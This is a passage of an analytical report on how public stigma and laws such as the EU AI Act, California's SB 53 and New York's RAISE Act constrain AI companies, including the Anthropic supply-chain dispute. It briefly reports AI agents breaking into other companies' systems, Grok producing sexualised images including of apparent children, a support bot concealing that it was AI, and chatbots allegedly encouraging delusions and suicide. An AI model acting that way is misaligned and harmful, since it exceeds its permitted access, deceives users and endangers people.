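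His approach is much gentler than Miller's. Bengio says he is not judging people who stay, and grants that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. He also offers them another place to work: LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop safer AI, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. LawZero needs researchers, so he has an interest in how they respond, but an alternative employer also makes it easier for people to act on their doubts.

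Others had already explained why a person who fears AI might work at a frontier company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had spent years studying the dangers of advanced AI, described his move to Anthropic, where he would help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. He could hardly do that work from outside. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a writer who uses the name CA23 acknowledges that Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices and that commercial success brings political influence. CA23 still considers the strategy deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic seems unlikely to have even a month's lead to spend on safety research when it matters most.

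The resignations did attract attention. In a television interview, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he truly believed that AI could kill everyone. Soares complains that Amodei changed the subject and suggested that Coxon was mainly worried about other companies, which Coxon promptly denied.

It is harder to find an effect on what the companies do. According to The News International, OpenAI was pausing training when Robinson's essay appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic had also just signed the White House accord. But their AI agents had recently broken into other companies' systems, which gave the two companies and the government a strong reason to act even if nobody had resigned. Anthropic loosened its pause commitment in February despite years of warnings from people many of its staff respected.

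### Does stigma punish candour?

A company that publishes its failures gives critics evidence against it, while a more secretive company may escape notice. The designer deciding whether to admit using AI faced the same problem. Nobody seems to have measured whether the most open AI companies lose the most trust, and the answer may depend on whether critics distinguish a company's failures from its decision to report them.

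Companies also attract suspicion when they warn about AI in general. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes commentators who dismiss these warnings as a way to raise share prices, distract people from present harms or persuade governments to ban smaller competitors. He points out that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Independent researchers are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or higher. If people treat every warning as a trick, a company has less reason to be honest about danger.

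Insiders may also need protection. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has linked their dismissal to Robinson's departure, and the company may have had good reasons. But outsiders learn about many breaches only from employees, so *q*, the chance of exposure, falls if employees are afraid to talk.

### Partisan disapproval

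Miller hoped that AI would offend people of every political persuasion, but some criticisms of AI companies already conflict. In *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, published in *The American Conservative*, Bokhari (2026) wrote that Anthropic had refused to embrace openness and competition. Soares and Zarkesh condemn the company for competing too hard. Anthropic can't satisfy both sides, and criticism from one may raise its standing with the other.

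If disapproval of an AI company follows party lines, the social harm to the company depends on which customers, recruits and officials it needs most. Partisan stigma is also less useful for passing a law that has to survive a change of government. Surveys show broad concern about AI, which suggests that critics can avoid this division, at least while they concentrate on dangers that people in both parties fear.

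### The ChatGPT boycott

The largest consumer protest of 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT, was mainly about politics and military contracts. It asked people to stop using ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI's president had given money to a pro-Trump committee. The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

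The data firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose by 295% on 28 February from the previous day. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude app rose by 51%, and it reached the top of Apple's American chart. The organisers said in early March that more than 1.5 million people had taken part. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI would have lost less than 0.2% of them even if every participant had been a regular user who left permanently. The one-day jump in uninstalls doesn't show how many people stayed away, and some may well have returned within weeks.

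Within days, Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI's deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said the company would add explicit limits on spying on Americans. Employees and journalists had also objected, so the change was not due to customers alone, and OpenAI could make it without giving up the contract.

The boycott is much weaker evidence that customers can slow the development of dangerous AI. Many of the people who left ChatGPT went to Claude, so they moved money from one frontier company to another. A boycott meant to slow the whole industry would have to persuade people to use less AI or choose products from companies that are not trying to build superintelligence.

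### Harassment and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat from a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home, but nobody was hurt. Most people who condemn AI companies take no part in such attacks, and in a 2023 essay Miller rejected violence as almost always counterproductive. Still, when critics call named individuals murderers of everyone's children, a few listeners may conclude that violence is justified.

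Violence can also set back the cause it is meant to serve. Omar Wasow (2020) estimated that violent protests in the United States in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, while peaceful protests had helped the civil rights movement. However, in experiments by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022), a faction using radical tactics made people more supportive of a moderate group with the same goals. Even so, frightened companies will probably tighten security and tell outsiders less, which would make their conduct harder to judge.

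Even without violence, Miller's version of stigma could hurt people who have done nothing wrong. He imagined landlords refusing to rent to AI researchers and nurseries turning away their children. The children didn't choose their parents' jobs, and researchers who quit might still be shunned if their neighbours don't hear about it.

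## What do binding rules on AI add, and where do they fall short?

Binding rules on AI add penalties for deception that the public can't detect, and they apply to companies with no reputation to lose. They do less to restrain frontier AI companies. The main American laws require these companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let them decide most of its content. The maximum fines are also tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. A government can also use its power against a company's own restrictions, as the US government did with Anthropic in 2026.

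### Telling people that AI is involved

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has some of the broadest rules against deceptive deployment. Its transparency duties, set out in Article 50, began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

| What the AI does | Who must act | Duty | Main exception |
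|---|---|---|---|
| Talks to people | The system's supplier | Make sure they know it is AI | It is obvious to a reasonably observant person |
| Generates text, images, audio or video | The system's supplier | Mark the output so that software can recognise it | Routine editing help |
| Makes a deepfake | Whoever uses the system | Disclose that the content is artificial | Art and satire need only an unobtrusive notice |
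| Writes text to inform the public about matters of public interest | Whoever uses the system | Disclose that AI wrote it | A person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December to start marking the systems' output. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

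A support bot like Cursor's "Sam" would now have to make clear to European customers that it was a bot. But the novel *Shy Girl* would probably not have needed a visible label, because the duty to label text doesn't cover fiction. The machine-readable mark could help in such cases, since a publisher could check for it without judging an author's style. However, people can often remove the mark by rewriting the text, and anyone running a covert influence operation can choose a model that doesn't add one.

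New York has a narrower rule for advertising. Since June 2026, advertisers have had to disclose conspicuously when they knowingly use a "synthetic performer", meaning an AI-made figure that looks like a real person but not anyone identifiable. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

A penalty for hiding AI use increases the loss from concealment but not the loss from honesty. In the earlier example of the designer, concealment was the better choice if the chance of exposure was below 25%. If exposure also brought a fine of 60, that threshold would fall to 10%. New York's fines are probably too small to deter concealment in a national campaign, though they may matter to a local shop.

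### From outrage to a ban

The EU's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent, began with a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, users started asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

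Outrage had some effect within two weeks. X first limited Grok's image tool on its network to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. By then, however, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok and Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation, so X faced government action as well as damage to its reputation. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised images in most of their tests, even when they told it the person had not consented.

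The EU's ban on "nudifier" systems took longer. The Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, before the scandal, mainly to simplify the rules. Parliament added the ban in its March 2026 position, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed on the ban in May "following global outrage" over Grok. It began to apply on 2 December, about 11 months after the scandal, and would probably have taken much longer if a suitable bill had not already been on its way through Parliament.

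The law reaches suppliers that public outrage could not, such as makers of specialist nudification apps, who have no respectable customers to lose because the abuse is their product. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that companies may not sell an AI system in the EU for nudification, or sell one without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The second prohibition covers general tools like Grok. Because the ban is in Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden practices, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

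### False claims about AI products

American authorities have mostly relied on older laws to pursue companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. The FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence, but did not admit wrongdoing. Workado claimed that its AI-text detector was 98% accurate, but the FTC said independent tests found it was only 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance. Workado settled in 2025 and must now have evidence for any accuracy claim.

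The FTC needed no new statute for these cases, and it could demand test results that a customer would never see. But enforcement depends on who runs the agency. In 2024 the FTC also ordered Rytr to stop selling an AI tool that could write detailed fake reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it cancelled that order, saying the original complaint had not shown a violation and the order burdened innovation.

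### How a promise became a duty

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, made safety frameworks a legal duty. In the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators justified the law by finding that the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them disclosed enough to protect the public. A large developer must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The final form of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats the finding almost word for word and imposes much the same duty.

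The European Union relies on the AI Act and on a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
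|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| **Who has the main safety duties** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| **Main duties** | Publish a framework and follow it; summarise risk assessments for new models | The same, with a more detailed framework and a disclosure statement filed with the state | Test models, reduce severe risks and secure the model; under the code, also write a framework and send the AI Office a report on each model |
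| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

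The EU code comes closest to a legally backed pause commitment. Its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable, and the AI Office can question that judgement. The two American laws require companies to explain how they handle catastrophic risks but do not limit how much risk they may take.

Under SB 53, a company that secretly ignores its framework risks a fine as well as a scandal. But it can weaken the framework openly if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company also decides which of its promises to put in the legally binding document. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and said that its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later, it withdrew its original pause commitment. SB 53 was already in force but did not prevent the change.

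### A million dollars and 40 minutes

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion. The table compares that with the largest fine under each law.

| Rule | Maximum fine for a company of this size | Share of annual revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.008% | 40 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.02% | 2 hours |
| EU duties for general-purpose AI | About $390 million | 3% | 11 days |
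| EU ban on nudification | About $910 million | 7% | 26 days |

Suppose a company would gain $20 million by skipping a safety test that its framework requires. A single fine under SB 53 would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught, because the fine would be only $1 million. A fine of $390 million would deter it if the chance of paying were just over 5%.

The comparison leaves out other costs. SB 53 sets its maximum fine "per violation" but doesn't explain how to count violations, so one episode might bring several fines. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a model's risks, restrict the model or recall it, which could cost far more than a fine. In the United States, people harmed by a model can still sue under ordinary liability law, and a published framework might help them show that the company knew about a danger and neglected its own precautions.

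A fine could also damage a company's reputation by confirming what critics had only suspected. Researchers found little such damage for most companies that pollute. The damage could be greater for an AI company found to have lied about safety, because staff, insurers and investors would have reason to doubt its other statements. SB 53 also makes exposure more likely by protecting employees who report dangers, but only if their job includes dealing with serious safety risks. An engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

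### Allegations and findings

No court has yet decided the most serious government cases so far against a frontier AI company. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to the news site Tech Policy Press, the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

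Older consumer-protection laws may expose OpenAI to larger penalties than SB 53 does. Florida's, for example, allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted each misled user as a separate violation, the penalty for misleading 100 users could reach $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation. These laws are better suited to cases where a company has deceived its customers than to cases where a dangerous model harms someone who never used it or read the company's claims.

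An early dispute shows that SB 53's central duty may be hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards in case the model itself misbehaved, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

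A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has good reason to write it loosely. New York's requirement to describe safeguards "in detail" may limit this, and the new office can make rules, but neither will have any effect until January 2027.

### Late, understaffed and out of reach

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and migration, were due to start in August 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that the EU published a postponement nine days before they were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation,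 says the delay gives officials time to finish technical standards and set up national authorities. That is sensible, since companies can't follow unfinished standards, but the people these systems assess will wait longer for protection.

Article 50 took effect on time, but its guidance was late. CMS's *EU AI Act Developments* (2026) notes that the Commission was consulting on draft guidelines until 3 June, two months before the duties applied. Some of the law's wording will also become clear only with experience. For example, "reasonable safety measures" against nudification could mean a simple word filter or months of testing.

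Agencies need technical experts to settle such questions, but they have to compete with some of the best-paying employers in the world to hire them. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, some of whom worked on research and industrial policy. In California, companies send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, an agency better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its new office, which should help it hire specialists.

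No single state can enforce its rules against every offender. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites, which had received about 200 million visits in six months. Several operators were abroad or unidentified. By mid-2025, ten sites had closed or were no longer available in California. That was more than disapproval had achieved, but users could still find another site or run a freely available model on their own computers. The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that sell there, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no office or assets in Europe.

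Companies can also weaken a law before it passes. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed the incidents that companies must report. Under the final law, companies must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. Anthropic supported the bill, while some industry groups opposed it.

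New York weakened its law even more. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum fines fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text has no such ban. One possible reason for the changes is that aligning the law with California's makes it easier for companies to comply with both. Another is lobbying. Leading the Future, a political group that AI investors and executives launched with more than $100 million, chose the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first electoral target.

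The federal government has pressured the states too. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation, according to the National Law Review.

### When the state punishes a restriction

The US government's dispute with Anthropic concerned the company's bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude under a contract that prohibited both uses. In late 2025 it told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two because it thought Claude was not safe or reliable enough for either purpose.

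On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits, or to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier over dangers such as spying or sabotage. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

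The government has a stronger case than the sabotage label suggests. Armed forces need tools that will work in the middle of an operation, and a supplier that decides which lawful missions are acceptable makes planning harder. Many people would also rather have an elected government than a company's executives make military decisions. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military must be able to make demands of a supplier it depends on. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI models are unpredictable and that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

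Two federal courts reached opposite results, partly because the government had used two different laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| **Law behind the designation** | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
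| **Result** | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| **Free speech** | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | No violation |
| **Main reasoning** | The government had no real basis for fearing sabotage, and gave Anthropic no proper chance to respond first | Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations |

The California judge, Rita Lin, accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but she objected to the wider punishment. She noted that Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor enforce the two limits technically, and that the department had given the company a top-secret clearance while those limits were in place. Hegseth had also threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a risk.

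Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her point matters for other companies because a supplier that states its limits openly gives the government a chance to buy elsewhere.

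The designation could cost Anthropic far more than any fine under the state safety laws. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) records that the company presented evidence that contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars might be cancelled. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. SB 53 also might not protect a company in a similar dispute, because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

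On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. Unless the ruling is overturned, any AI company that sells to the Pentagon has to consider that a safety limit in its contract could become grounds for excluding the company.
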